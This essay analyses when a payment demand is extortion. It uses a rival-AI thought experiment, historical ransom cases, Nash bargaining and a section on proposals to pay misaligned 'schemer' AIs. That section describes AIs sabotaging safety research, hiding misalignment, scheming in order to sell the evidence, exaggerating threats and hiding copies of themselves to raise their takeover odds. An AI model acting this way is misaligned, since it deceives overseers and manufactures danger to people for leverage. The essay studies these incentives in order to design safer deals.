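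Targets can also prepare. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that much of the contest happens before anyone makes a threat. A likely target might hold its wealth in forms that an extorter can't use, such as knowledge, or agree with other likely targets to support one another. The guardian might help the people more by making the region harder to enter than by arguing about baselines after the rival arrives.

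### Which date to use

Refusing can deter only steps that rivals have not yet taken, which suggests how far back the guardian should set the no-payment baseline. It can list the steps that led to the danger, such as sending the message, moving in or building a successor, and ask whether the rival would have taken each one if it had been certain that nobody would ever pay. The baseline should start just before the earliest step the rival would not have taken. If the rival would have taken every step anyway, the baseline can start from the present, and the guardian need not trace the rival's history back to the people who built it.

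If the guardian always judged proposals against the present situation, rivals would learn to create a danger first and then ask for payment to remove it. The guardian would treat every such proposal as an offer and pay, which would attract more rivals, just as ransoms have sometimes led captors to seize more people.

Starting from the early date can harm the people in the region, however. The rival is already there, and refusing won't make it leave. If the guardian refuses on principle, a million people die and the guardian ends up 80 units worse off than if it had paid. Refusing gains nothing unless other rivals are watching. Suppose they are, and that each will move into some other region and demand 20 units if the guardian pays, but will stay away if it refuses. Refusing then leaves the guardian better off overall only if it deters more than four of them.

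Even when refusing would save resources in the long run, the guardian may find it hard to refuse, because people would die now. If it had enough resources to meet every demand, nobody would have to die. But if it had only 100 units, it could meet five demands, and the people in the sixth region would die.

In this example, any price between 8 and 10 units avoids both losses. Suppose the guardian is known never to pay more than 9 to a rival that has moved in. A rival that is already there gets 9 by accepting and 8 by clearing the land, so it should accept. A rival that is still elsewhere would have to spend 10 to get 9, so it should stay where it is. Such prices exist whenever moving in costs more than the land is worth, which is also when a rival would come only for the payment.

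But the guardian would need to know both figures, and the rival has reason to overstate what the land is worth. A rival that wants a reputation for holding out might also turn down 9 units and clear the region. If it can easily move on to the next region, the gap between the two figures may close.

### Photographers, insurers and protection rackets

The photographer in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has taken of them, can be in the rival's position. Suppose a newspaper would give him $200 for the pictures, he gave up $300 of other work to wait outside the hotel, and the couple would pay $1,000. Once he has the pictures, he will sell them to the newspaper if the couple refuse, so he is making them an offer. But he would have spent the day elsewhere if he had been certain that couples never pay, so judged from before he took the pictures,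 he is making a threat.

An earlier date doesn't help with photographers who planned nothing and work near hotels only because the others went out of business. We could go back through one such photographer's whole career without finding a step he took in the hope of being paid by a couple, because the effect of the payments shows only in the trade as a whole.

A refusal policy can still work in such a case, but more slowly. A photographer who plans to sell to couples can change his plans as soon as he hears that they won't pay, but photographers without such a plan disappear only as they go out of business. A guardian facing a rival AI that sincerely wants the land should therefore ask whether payment affects which AIs get built or kept. If the rival's makers review their AIs every month and keep the ones that bring in money, refusing may change what they build next. If the rival is the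 only one of its kind and its makers are gone, refusing will change nothing, and the guardian should treat its proposal like the land version.

A fair reply is that the real problem is an AI's willingness to clear inhabited land, which payment only reveals. Such an AI would be dangerous even if nobody ever paid it, but payments can still affect how many such AIs there are.

An insurer and a protection racket both take money from a shopkeeper who is afraid of fire. Shops would still burn down if nobody bought insurance, but the racket would have no reason to burn any if nobody ever paid it. To collect its fees, it has to set fire to some shops, or at least show that it could. Some rackets do keep other gangs away, and to that extent the shopkeeper gets something for the money.

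*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that insurers might act to maintain or increase long-term risks, because their business can't exist without those risks. Suppose insurers block a fire-safety rule and, as a result, 12 houses in a thousand burn each year instead of 10. If nobody ever bought insurance, the insurers would have no reason to block the rule, so a sixth of the danger exists only because people pay to be covered against it. A homeowner should probably buy the insurance anyway, since one household's refusal won't get the rule adopted.

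### Looking at what the proposer spent

The move-in rival, the photographer who waits outside the hotel and the protection racket all spend something to be able to ask for money. This suggests a simpler definition of extortion as spending resources to worsen somebody's position in order to bargain with them. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* raises the related possibility that the default is the situation in which the parties spend less of what they control purely as a means to something else.

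This would be easier to apply than the no-payment baseline, because spending leaves evidence. If the guardian sees a rival spend 10 units to reach land worth 8, it has good reason to ask where the rival expects to get the other 2.

But some threats can be made without spending anything. A blackmailer may find a compromising letter by chance and be able to publish it for free. If the rival could kill the people without spending the 3 units, the hostage version would involve no spending, and it would still be a threat. The photographers who ended up near hotels by luck didn't spend anything for the purpose either.

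The definition also covers too much. A union that saves for a strike spends money to weaken the employer's position, and a woman who takes self-defence classes to keep her purse weakens a thief's position. We could make an exception for people protecting what they have a right to, but then the definition would depend on the moral baseline. A shopper who spends a day collecting prices from other shops also weakens the seller's position, but the day isn't wasted even if the seller won't lower the price, because the shopper may find a better deal.

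Spending can also serve two purposes, as the rival's 10 units do. To decide how much of it was meant for bargaining, we have to ask how much the rival would have spent if nobody would ever pay. So the definition still relies on the no-payment baseline, but unexplained spending is good evidence of what that baseline is.

### Paying misaligned AIs to cooperate

Some AI safety researchers want to pay misaligned AIs to cooperate with people. This raises the same problem, because the payments might reward AIs for being dangerous or for seeming dangerous.

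The best-known proposal is Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris. A schemer is an AI that hides its misaligned goals and acts strategically to advance them. In the proposal's fictional example, an AI called CoCo-Q has no realistic chance of taking over the world in March 2028, so it mostly does its work and sometimes sabotages safety research without anyone noticing. In December the company deploys a more capable model that is also misaligned, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

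The authors think a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented this. The company would give money to a foundation that looks after CoCo-Q's interests, and the foundation would hold most of it until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. In return, CoCo-Q would show how it is misaligned, stop the sabotage and report any security holes it knew about.

Peter Salib, a law professor, has argued alongside Simon Goldstein for giving AIs legal rights. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026), he said that an agent with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left. He thinks AIs should be able to own property and make contracts, as corporations do, whether or not they are sentient.

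A commenter under *Making deals with early schemers* objects that making such deals breaks the rule against negotiating with terrorists and announces in advance that it will be broken. The reply is that refusing to pay ransoms makes sense because it deters kidnappers, but "conditional on the AI already being misaligned", people are better off if the AI offers a deal than if it doesn't.

That condition amounts to choosing the late date. The early date gives the same answer about the AI's goals, because developers don't mean to train misaligned AIs and an AI doesn't acquire its goals in the hope of being paid to give them up. As in the land version, a company that never paid would still have the misaligned AI. But an AI that knows about the deals can choose how much to sabotage, what to hide and what to claim. Those choices resemble moving in, and the reply doesn't cover them.

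Transformer gives the example of a company that promises $5,000 for each piece of verifiable evidence of past scheming. An AI might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. It would be like the photographer outside the hotel. Lowering the payment until scheming isn't worth the effort won't help, because planting a flaw in some code may take an AI almost no effort.

Redwood Research notes a related problem: AIs trained on news of such deals might come forward without having schemed at all. It proposes paying only AIs that are actually scheming and can help. This would exclude impostors but make scheming a condition of payment. To reduce the danger of encouraging scheming, a company could pay only for scheming that began before the offer. It could also make deals with a wider range of AIs, which Redwood considers for other reasons, so that honest AIs could earn something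 too.

Another commenter suggests a promise that needs no negotiation. The company would announce that it will generously reward any AI it later finds to have passed up chances to sabotage its research. The AI wouldn't have to confess to anything. But the commenter would also reward an AI for working harder on alignment than its own values would have led it to, so a hostile AI would get a larger reward than a friendly one for the same work.

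The size of the payment can create a similar incentive. A third commenter proposes paying easily satisfied AIs much less than AIs that always want more resources, and one of the authors agrees. This spends money efficiently if the AIs' goals are fixed and known. But an AI that expected to be paid this way would have a reason to claim that it always wants more, and one that could edit its own goals might have a reason to make that claim true.

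An AI could also exaggerate the danger from somebody else. A reader of Redwood Research's post worries that an early schemer might lie about how threatening its successor will be to get better terms. People can protect themselves by paying for evidence they can check. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) is most optimistic about buying evidence of misalignment that people can verify immediately. For example, it suggests asking a schemer that the company has already withdrawn from use to point out where its copies colluded. An AI in that position has little chance to create new dangers, though its successors might still learn from the payment.

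Lukas Finnveden, who also works at Redwood Research, thinks that just learning that the AIs are misaligned may provide more of the benefit than the proposal suggests. If he is right, a company could limit the problem by capping the number of payments. The first convincing confession might change its plans, but it would learn little from the fiftieth, so it wouldn't need to keep offering to pay for each new one.

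Dealing with more capable AIs is harder. *Agenda*, a plan for institutions that would let people trade with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI that thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world. The AI offers not to try if it gets a fifth of the future. The developers then reveal defences that cut its real chance to 5%, and its share shrinks. On these terms, an AI that raised its chance from 5% to 20% before negotiating, perhaps by hiding copies of itself, would get a larger share for doing so. The plan calls for rewarding negotiation in good faith while "not making it profitable to manufacture threats", but leaves open how to do this. It does point out that better security lowers the AI's chances and so the share it can bargain for. Better security would also make it harder for an AI to create a danger.

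Other proposals would change what AIs want or what they already have. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. A misaligned AI with that preference might settle for a modest payment instead of gambling on a rebellion. It should also be warier of spending resources to create a danger that perhaps no one will pay it to remove.

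Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes giving AIs the things they want that cost little. An AI that gets these things anyway gains nothing by seeming dangerous. But if it also wants to disempower its developers, it can concentrate entirely on that. It also has less reason to accept a deal, as *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out.

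A little experimental evidence suggests that money may not be the main attraction. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish gave Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters, sometimes with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they made the donation. But the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. If that held for dangerous AIs, people could get some cooperation without paying the AIs to remove a danger. The evidence for that is weak, though, because it comes from one older model objecting to tasks it disliked.

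Developers could try punishment instead of payment. A commenter under *Making deals with early schemers* imagines an AI that gets 10 by cooperating and 100 by successfully defecting, and wants to make its payoff from a failed defection as low as possible. If that payoff is 0, the AI does better by defecting whenever its chance of success is above 10%. If it is −100, the chance must be above 55%. People who replied call this immoral and dangerous. One adds that humans would then be acting like the terrorists, since they would have no reason to threaten an AI that they knew would not respond, and that the AI could reasonably refuse to give in.

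Most of the safeguards depend on knowing when the danger began. Redwood Research expects that people will eventually have much better tools for reading an AI's motives, and that these could reveal whether an early AI had sabotaged its work or held back useful ideas. The same tools might show whether the sabotage started before the AI learned that somebody would pay it to stop, but only if the company has kept its records from that time.

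## Three historical proposals to release people for money or goods

Governments and charities have faced proposals much like the rival's, and some are documented well enough to test the baselines. In 1944 the SS proposed to release Jews in return for trucks. From the early 1960s to 1989, East Germany sold political prisoners to West Germany. In the 1990s, Western charities bought the freedom of people held as slaves in Sudan.

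All three proposals were offers by the expected baseline, because without payment the people would have died or stayed in prison or slavery, and threats by the moral baseline, because nobody had a right to kill, jail or enslave them. Only the no-payment baseline distinguishes between the proposals, and it depends on facts that were hard to learn at the time.

### Joel Brand and the trucks

Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer in charge of deporting Europe's Jews to the death camps, arrived in Hungary with the German invasion of March 1944. On 25 April he sent for Joel Brand, a member of a Jewish rescue committee in Budapest, and proposed to sell him a million Jews. He later named his price: 10,000 trucks (one for every 100 people), 200 tons of tea, 800 tons of coffee, two million cases of soap, and some tungsten and other materials. The trucks were meant mainly for the war against the Soviet Union.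 Erbelding, in *June 4, 1944*, notes that reports of the terms vary and that the terms changed over the summer. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nazis & the Jews* quotes Eichmann as saying that once the trucks arrived, "the liquidation machine in Auschwitz will be stopped".

Brand reached Istanbul on 19 May to pass this on to the Jewish Agency, which represented the Jews of Palestine, and through it to the Allies. The mass deportations had begun four days earlier. By 9 July, 147 trains had taken about 437,000 people out of Hungary, roughly 7,800 a day, nearly all of them to Auschwitz, where the SS gassed most of them on arrival.

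The SS had already murdered millions of people without asking for trucks. The killing used trains and guards that Germany needed for the war, so in its use of resources it resembles the hostage version of the guardian's problem. But the Nazi leaders wanted the deaths for their own sake and would have gone on killing even if they had been certain that nobody would ever pay, so the proposal was an offer by the no-payment baseline.

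Eichmann's conduct supports this. On the day Brand left for Istanbul, Eichmann was at Auschwitz. When the commandant told him that the camp would struggle to process so many people, Eichmann ordered the staff to gas new arrivals without first picking out those fit to work. The historian Yehuda Bauer argues that Eichmann wanted to murder Jews, not sell them, and reluctantly carried a message for Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS.

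The Allies knew the killing was under way. The British arrested Brand on 7 June, as Yad Vashem's *Brand, Joel* records, and questioned him in Cairo for weeks. On 11 June he told Moshe Sharett of the Jewish Agency that the Germans had killed six million Jews and that only two million were left. A month later Churchill called the murders probably the greatest and most horrible crime ever committed, and in the same message ruled out "negotiations of any kind on this subject".

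The British had several reasons for refusing. They thought Himmler was using Brand as cover for a peace deal with the West that would leave out the Soviet Union. Brand's travelling companion, a smuggler who worked for several intelligence services, later testified that this was the purpose of the trip. Trucks for the eastern front would have enraged the Soviets just as the Allies were landing in Normandy. If the SS had released huge numbers of people in central Europe, Allied military operations there might have had to stop. Bauer adds that the British feared large-scale Jewish immigration to Palestine. The Americans were more willing to talk, but Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, suggested at most asking for safe passage for a few thousand people, without saying what Britain would give in return.

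*The Times* gave another reason when the story leaked in July. It called the proposal attempted blackmail and warned that a blackmailer who gets paid raises his price. This is the usual argument for a refusal policy, but it doesn't fit the case well, because refusing could not discourage killings that the SS had started without any hope of payment. If the SS had expected to sell its prisoners, it might even have had a reason to keep more of them alive.

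The better arguments for refusing were that ten thousand trucks might have lengthened the war, and with it the killing, and that the promise to release people was unreliable. In April, Brand's committee had paid $200,000 to one of Eichmann's assistants, who said there would be no deportations while they negotiated. The trains started leaving about six weeks later. After the war another SS officer, Kurt Becher, recalled Himmler's instructions for dealing with the Jews as "Promise them whatever you want."

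Still, the Allies may have been able to test the promise without first delivering any goods. Eichmann had told Brand he would release the first 100,000 people as soon as Brand returned with news that the Allies agreed. The Jewish Agency wanted to keep the Germans talking, so in late May it drafted terms for Brand to take back, including $400,000 for every 1,000 people allowed to go to Palestine. It is hard to say whether this would have saved anyone. Eichmann testified in 1961 that his orders were to continue the deportations until Brand returned with an agreement. The historian Randolph Braham doubted that Himmler ever meant to release large numbers of Jews. Those who disagree point out that Himmler authorised talks in Switzerland later that year, which is difficult to explain if he had no such intention.

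Smaller payments freed some people. Brand's colleague Rezső Kasztner negotiated a train that left Budapest on 30 June with about 1,684 passengers, for whom the committee paid Becher $1,000 each. After a detour to the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp, nearly all reached Switzerland by December. An Israeli judge later described the train as a payoff to Kasztner for not doing more to warn other Jews, which had helped Eichmann keep order. Israel's Supreme Court overturned most of that ruling. If the judge was right, though, the SS also got help keeping order, which was more valuable to it than the $1,000 per passenger.

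Pressure on the Hungarian government, not a deal for trucks, stopped the mass deportations within weeks. Miklós Horthy, Hungary's head of state, saw an intercepted cable in which the Jewish Agency's Geneva office asked London to hold Hungarian ministers personally responsible for the killings, and on 7 July he ordered the deportations to end. So what the SS would do if nobody paid depended partly on the Hungarian government. While Horthy's order held, a payment to spare the Jews still in Budapest would have bought far less than it would have a month earlier.

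### East Germany's political prisoners

West Germany's government had for years rejected trading goods for prisoners as immoral. It changed its mind after 1961, when the Berlin Wall made it clear that the East German regime would last. Goethe-Institut's *Negotiations in the shadows* puts the total at 33,755 prisoners released for 3.5 billion Deutschmarks. Gedenkbibliothek's *Freikauf politischer Häftlinge 1963-1989* (2003), a memorial library's report of a lecture by the historian Johannes Raschka, gives 32,000 prisoners and 3.4 billion. Both work out to a little over 100,000 marks per prisoner.

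The first eight prisoners, in late 1963, cost 40,000 marks each. According to Raschka, a flat rate of 96,000 marks applied from 1977, but the price could be much higher for a prisoner with a long sentence, a lot of it left to serve, or a good education. These surcharges may explain why the average is higher than the flat rate. Young and Smardz (1983), in *Political Prisoners for Sale*, reported that Bonn spent an average of $5 million a year on some 1,000 prisoners. This widely read figure can't be right, because it comes to $5,000 each, less than half the lowest price they mention. According to the Berlin Wall's *Buying freedom*, Bonn spent more than 100 million marks in 1975 alone.

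Bonn mostly paid in goods, hoping that ordinary East Germans would benefit, and called the trade "special efforts in the humanitarian field". In an interview in German History in Documents and Images, Hans Otto Bräutigam, who headed West Germany's mission in East Berlin in the 1980s, said that every West German government considered it a deep political and moral question to do what was humanly possible to free prisoners and reunite families. A spokesman for Amnesty International objected to attaching any conditions to the prisoners' release. Gerhard Reddemann, a West German politician, replied that there was no choice when dealing with a dictatorship.

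For the people already in prison when the trade began, the proposal was clearly an offer by the no-payment baseline, because East Germany had not jailed them in order to sell them. In 1962, when word came that East Germany would release 1,000 prisoners for hard currency, a West German legal-aid office could quickly draw up a list from files it had been collecting for years. Most of the prisoners on the list were serving long sentences.

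Later prisoners are harder to classify, because by then the regime knew what it could get for them. Raschka describes a 105-minute trial in Dresden in October 1974 of a woman who had failed to report somebody who helped with an escape attempt. The prosecution had already asked for 18 months when an order to ask for two years arrived from East Berlin, two minutes too late. The judge and the prosecutor agreed that the court would exceed the original request. The prosecutor told the judge that it wouldn't hurt the woman either way, and that she should remember that the republic needed hard currency.

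This is the most direct evidence that money affected sentences, but it is a remark by one prosecutor, who may have been guessing at the reason for the order. If he was right, the woman's prison sentence was partly an offer and partly a threat, because she would have served 18 months whether or not Bonn ever paid, and the other six months were added to raise her price. A price that didn't depend on the sentence would have removed the incentive to lengthen it. Bonn's flat rate reduced that incentive, but the surcharge for long sentences restored it.

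West German officials differed on the risk that the buyouts would lead East Germany to imprison more people. In 1983 one told Young and Smardz that there was no sign of this happening. Heinrich Windelen, the minister responsible, later confirmed that a record 2,500 prisoners had come out in 1985 but wouldn't say what they had cost. He told the Los Angeles Times (*2,500 Political Prisoners Ransomed by W. Germany*, 1986) that he didn't want to encourage East Germany "to stock up". Keeping the price out of the newspapers can't have done much to prevent that, since the East German government knew what it was getting.

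The secrecy mattered more for ordinary East Germans, some of whom learned about the trade from West German television and went to prison on purpose. About a third of the 370 former political prisoners Raschka surveyed said they had counted on Bonn to buy them out, and one compared this to a tightrope walker's net. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, found that 146 people who wanted to emigrate had deliberately provoked their own arrest in 1986, or 17.4% of those in prison for such reasons.

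These 146 people complicate the test. They would not have been in prison if nobody had ever paid, so the payments increased the number of prisoners. But the regime was not arresting them for the money, and would have jailed anyone who did what they did even without a buyer. A rising number of prisoners therefore doesn't prove extortion. A Stasi department head complained in 1987 that prison had lost most of its power to deter because of the sales, which suggests that the payments were also weakening the system that supplied the prisoners.

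Arrests also rose for reasons that had nothing to do with payment. In *Economic Opportunities, Emigration and Exit Prisoners*, Horz and Marbach (2020) rebuilt East Germany's secret prisoner database from archives and compared occupations whose prospects in the West had changed by different amounts. They found that as opportunities in West Germany improved, more people went to prison for trying to cross the border. CDDRL's *Emigration Policy Under Authoritarianism and Incentives to Break the Law* describes Hans Lueders's finding that letting some people leave made others more eager to go, which led to more law-breaking. These findings mean that arrests would probably have varied a good deal even without the ransom income, though they don't rule out that it had an effect.

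For most of the prisoners, then, East Germany was making an offer, with some threats mixed in. No one knows how many extra months people served because of their price.

### Buying freedom in Sudan

During Sudan's civil war, raiders from the Baggara people attacked Dinka villages in the south. They killed many of the men, stole the livestock, burned the houses, and took women and children north as slaves. Christian Solidarity International, a charity, began buying captives to free them. According to Cowen and Tabarrok's textbook, a Harvard student who travelled with the charity in 2000 helped buy the freedom of 4,000 people. The usual price was about $50 a person, so this would have cost around $200,000.

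Another charity, Christian Freedom International, argued that the purchases could make a bad situation worse by giving raiders another reason to raid. Critics also alleged that some sales were frauds in which one villager posed as a slave trader, others posed as slaves, and they later shared the money. A staged sale is neither a threat nor an offer, since nobody is in danger.

Christian Solidarity International replied that since 1998 it had been freeing more and more people while raids declined, and that a United Nations investigator had confirmed the trend. Rogers and Swinnerton (2004), in *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*, point out that others were also trying to stop the raids at the time. They agree with the scholar Jok Madut Jok that there is no evidence from which to judge how the purchases affected raiding.

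Economic theory can narrow the possible effects of buying slaves' freedom. Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger worked out the basic model in a chapter of *Buying Freedom*, a collection that the philosophers Kwame Anthony Appiah and Martin Bunzl edited. In their model, redeemers, who buy slaves to free them, add to demand and so raise the price. At the higher price, slave owners buy fewer people and raiders capture more.

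Suppose that for each dollar the price rises, owners buy *d* fewer people and raiders capture *s* more. If redeemers buy *R* people, the price has to rise until the two changes add up to *R*. The number of people left in slavery then falls by *R* × *d*/(*d* + *s*), and the number captured rises by *R* × *s*/(*d* + *s*).

Cowen and Tabarrok, in *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*, give an invented example:

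| | Without redeemers | With redeemers |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $15 | $30 |
| People captured | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| People freed | 0 | 1,600 |
| People left in slavery | 1,000 | 600 |

The redeemers free 1,600 people, but raiders would not have captured 1,200 of them without the redemptions, so the net gain is 400, or one person for every four purchases. If raiders could capture no additional people, *s* would be 0 and every purchase would be a net gain. If they could easily capture more, the gain would shrink towards zero but not become a loss. Bunzl had feared that freeing one person might lead to the enslavement of several, but he learned from the economists that buying ten people's freedom leads to at most ten new captures and probably fewer.

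That result is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts only the people who remain in slavery. Rogers and Swinnerton stress that everyone captured suffers the capture itself, including those who are free again a month later. Let *r* be the harm a raid does per person captured, and *L* the harm of the years in slavery that follow. In the example, redemption adds 1,200*r* and removes 400*L*, so it does good overall only if *L* is more than three times *r*. In Sudan *r* was enormous, since it included the murdered relatives and burned villages. Rogers and Swinnerton think the initial violence may have been most of the physical harm that slaves there suffered, and they advise redeemers in such places to be extremely cautious. They are less worried where traffickers trick people into leaving home, because most of the harm there seems to come after the victim arrives.

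Redeemers also argued that they couldn't have been driving up demand because the price had stayed at about $50. According to other accounts, the price rose noticeably in the early years and fell later. Rogers and Swinnerton show that even a steady price would be weak evidence for the redeemers' claim. If finding a buyer takes time, redeemers make raiding more profitable by shortening the wait.

A low price can even keep redeemers from freeing people already in slavery. Suppose a captive's work is worth $100 to a slaveholder, and raiders and buyers split that value evenly, so raiders sell captives for $50. Slaveholders won't sell anyone for less than $100, so a redeemer who insists on paying $50 can buy only from raiders. A redeemer who paid a little over $100 could free people whom slaveholders already had, and might even discourage raids, because raiders would have to compete with slaveholders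 for buyers.

Raiders could sell captives to slaveholders or to redeemers, who paid to free them. The no-payment baseline excludes only payments to free people. It still includes the money a raider could get from a slaveholder, which is like the 8 units that the land is worth to the rival. If nobody at all paid for captives, most raids would presumably stop. A raider who would otherwise sell a woman to a slaveholder is making the redeemer an offer, while one who captured her because redeemers were coming is making a threat, even if her situation and the price are the same in both cases.

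A redeemer can't tell which kind of raider is selling a captive, and may not be able to find out. For the programme as a whole, the fraction *s*/(*d* + *s*) measures how much of the trade is threat. It is three quarters in the textbook example, but nobody knows what it was in Sudan.

Rogers and Swinnerton mention two alternatives, helping Dinka families resettle abroad or paying the Baggara not to raid. Resettlement gives nothing to the raiders. Paying the Baggara would be a fair trade if they would have raided anyway, but other groups might start raiding to be paid to stop.

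### Judging a proposal on incomplete evidence

In all three cases, the best evidence about the no-payment baseline came from before anyone had paid, when the SS was already murdering people, East Germany was already jailing people, and raiders were already selling captives to slaveholders. This evidence shows that the danger was real at the outset, but not how much of the later danger the payments caused, which is what officials in Bonn and the charities in Sudan most needed to know.

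An apparently successful payment is poor evidence too. In 1942 a group of Jewish leaders in Slovakia paid about $50,000 to the same SS officer who later took money from Brand's committee. Only two more transports left for Poland after that. The group believed its bribe had worked, but the deportations had stopped for other reasons, including bribes to Slovak officials, government papers that protected many Jews, and an intervention by the Vatican. Its belief in the bribe encouraged the group to plan a much bigger ransom for the Jews of Europe, which failed. Christian Solidarity International may have made a similar mistake about the raids in Sudan.

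The guardian could be misled in the same way. If it pays and the people live, it still won't know whether its rival wants land or is holding hostages, because either kind of rival would have spared them.

The rival's behavior in cases where nobody would have paid is a better guide. The same comparison is possible for East Germany, which sold political prisoners and kept ordinary criminals. If sentences for political crimes grew longer after 1963 while sentences for theft did not, that would suggest the payments were the cause, although the regime might also have been growing more afraid of its critics.

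Even without this evidence, the people asked to pay had some control over the terms. West Germany could have refused to pay more for prisoners with longer sentences without knowing how many judges considered hard currency when sentencing. The British could have asked Eichmann to release the first 100,000 people before deciding whether he was serious about the rest.

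## How the baseline sets the price of a deal

West Germany had to decide how much to pay for each prisoner as well as whether to pay at all, and the guardian faces the same two decisions. The rival has named a price of 20 units, but the guardian can haggle, and how far it can reasonably push depends on what it thinks will happen without a deal. The no-deal point, which economists usually call the disagreement point or threat point, is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. It plays the same role in bargaining theory as the baseline does in the debate about threats and offers.

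### Splitting the gains from a deal

John Nash set out the standard theory of bargaining in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considers two people who are rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He requires that no other available bargain be better for both of them than the one they reach, that both gain equally if their positions are symmetrical, and that removing options they wouldn't have chosen leave the result unchanged.

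Only one rule meets these conditions. It selects the bargain with the largest product of gains, (*x* − *g*)(*y* − *r*), where *x* and *y* are what the two sides get from the bargain, and *g* and *r* are what they would get without one.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's figures Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If the figures were dollars and the two could also pay each other, they could raise their total gain to $18 by giving each item to whoever valued it more. A payment from Bill to Jack would then leave each of them $9 better off.

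The guardian and the rival can pay each other too. If the people live, the rival gains whatever the guardian pays, so their payoffs always add up to zero. At a price of *t*, the guardian's gain from the deal is −*t* − *g* and the rival's is *t* − *r*. The sum of these gains doesn't depend on *t*, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

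*t* = (*r* − *g*) / 2

The price is half the difference between the rival's no-deal payoff and the guardian's. In the land version it is (8 − (−100)) / 2 = 54, and each side ends up 46 units better off than without a deal. In the hostage version it is (−3 − (−100)) / 2 = 48.5 if the threatened killing counts as the no-deal point. If leaving the people alone counts as the no-deal point instead, both no-deal payoffs are 0, so the price is 0.

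In the land version, the rival's demand for 20 units is therefore less than half of an even split. In the hostage version, the no-deal point alone determines whether the demand is a bargain or 20 units too much.

Under the formula, the guardian also pays more the more it values the people's lives. If it valued them at 40 units instead of 100, the price in the land version would fall from 54 to 24. So the guardian has a reason to hide how much it cares, just as the rival has a reason to exaggerate what the land is worth. Nash's model rules out both deceptions by assuming that each side knows the other's preferences.

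Nash limited his 1950 solution to cases where neither side can affect the other without consent. A baker who doesn't sell, for example, leaves the customer as she was. The rival can kill the people without the guardian's consent, so strictly speaking neither version meets this condition. The land version still fits easily, since the rival will clear the land for its own reasons if the talks fail. For the hostage version, someone has to explain why the rival's threat should count at all.

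### Choosing threats for their effect on the price

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cover threats. Each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail. These two choices fix the no-deal point, and the sides then split the gains by the 1950 rule. Both can foresee the split, so each chooses its threat for its effect on the split.

The price depends only on *r* − *g*, so the rival wants to raise that difference and the guardian wants to lower it. In the hostage version, the difference is 0 if the rival leaves the people alone and 97 if it kills them, so the rival threatens to kill them and gets 48.5 units.

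A threat raises the price if it would hurt the guardian more than the rival. If the rival would lose 150 units by killing the people, instead of 3, the guardian's loss minus the rival's would be −50, and the rival would do better to make no threat. Schelling's point that a threat can work even when it would hurt the threatener more doesn't hold in Nash's model, because the threatener would have more to lose if the talks broke down.

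The guardian can make threats too. Suppose it could destroy 10 units of the rival's equipment while losing 2 units itself. Threatening this would cut the price by 4 units, to 50 in the land version and 44.5 in the hostage version. If the rival had no power over anyone, the same threat would get the guardian 4 units from the rival, so the model doesn't distinguish defence from extortion.

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice threatens to press a button that would cost her $500 and Bob $10,000. Nash's model would award her $4,750, nearly five times what she asks for. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost her $2,500 and Bob $11,000. The essay treats this as a big improvement for Bob, because his loss for each dollar she loses falls from $20 to $4.40.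 Yet the price in Nash's model falls only to $4,250, because it depends on the difference between the two losses, not their ratio. The ratio probably matters more in practice, since it affects whether Bob believes her threat.

Nash's model assumes that both sides are bound to carry out their threats if they don't reach a deal. But Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining under the threat of a nuclear option*, note that a threat to do enormous damage may not be credible when carrying it out would also badly hurt the threatener. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

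The agreement also has to be binding, since the rival in the land version would still gain by clearing the land after being paid. Paying in instalments doesn't solve this if everyone knows which instalment is the last. Once the rival has that one, it will clear the land, so the guardian has no reason to pay it. The rival can foresee this and will clear the land sooner, which removes the reason to pay the previous instalment, and so on back to the first. Payments with no fixed end can work, as long as the rival always expects the remaining payments to be worth more than 8 units.

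### The coco value

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai found a simpler way to calculate such prices. Their "coco" value, short for cooperative-competitive, splits any two-player game with payments into two parts. In the cooperative part, the players maximize their total payoff and share it equally. In the competitive part, each tries to do as well as possible relative to the other, and the player who comes out ahead receives half the difference between their payoffs from the other player.

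*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot-dog sellers. The beach has 200 customers and the airport has 80. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. The best total is $680, with the first seller at the beach and the second at the airport, so the cooperative part gives each of them $340. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where the first makes $300 and the second $100. Half of that difference, $100, is added to the first seller's share and subtracted from the second's. The first should therefore end up with $440 and the second with $240, so the first pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

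In the rival's case, the best total is 0, reached when the people stay alive, so the cooperative part gives each side nothing. The competitive part gives the rival half of 108, or 54, in the land version and half of 97, or 48.5, in the hostage version. Nash's 1953 model gives the same prices. The coco value is easier to compute, but it rewards threats just as much.

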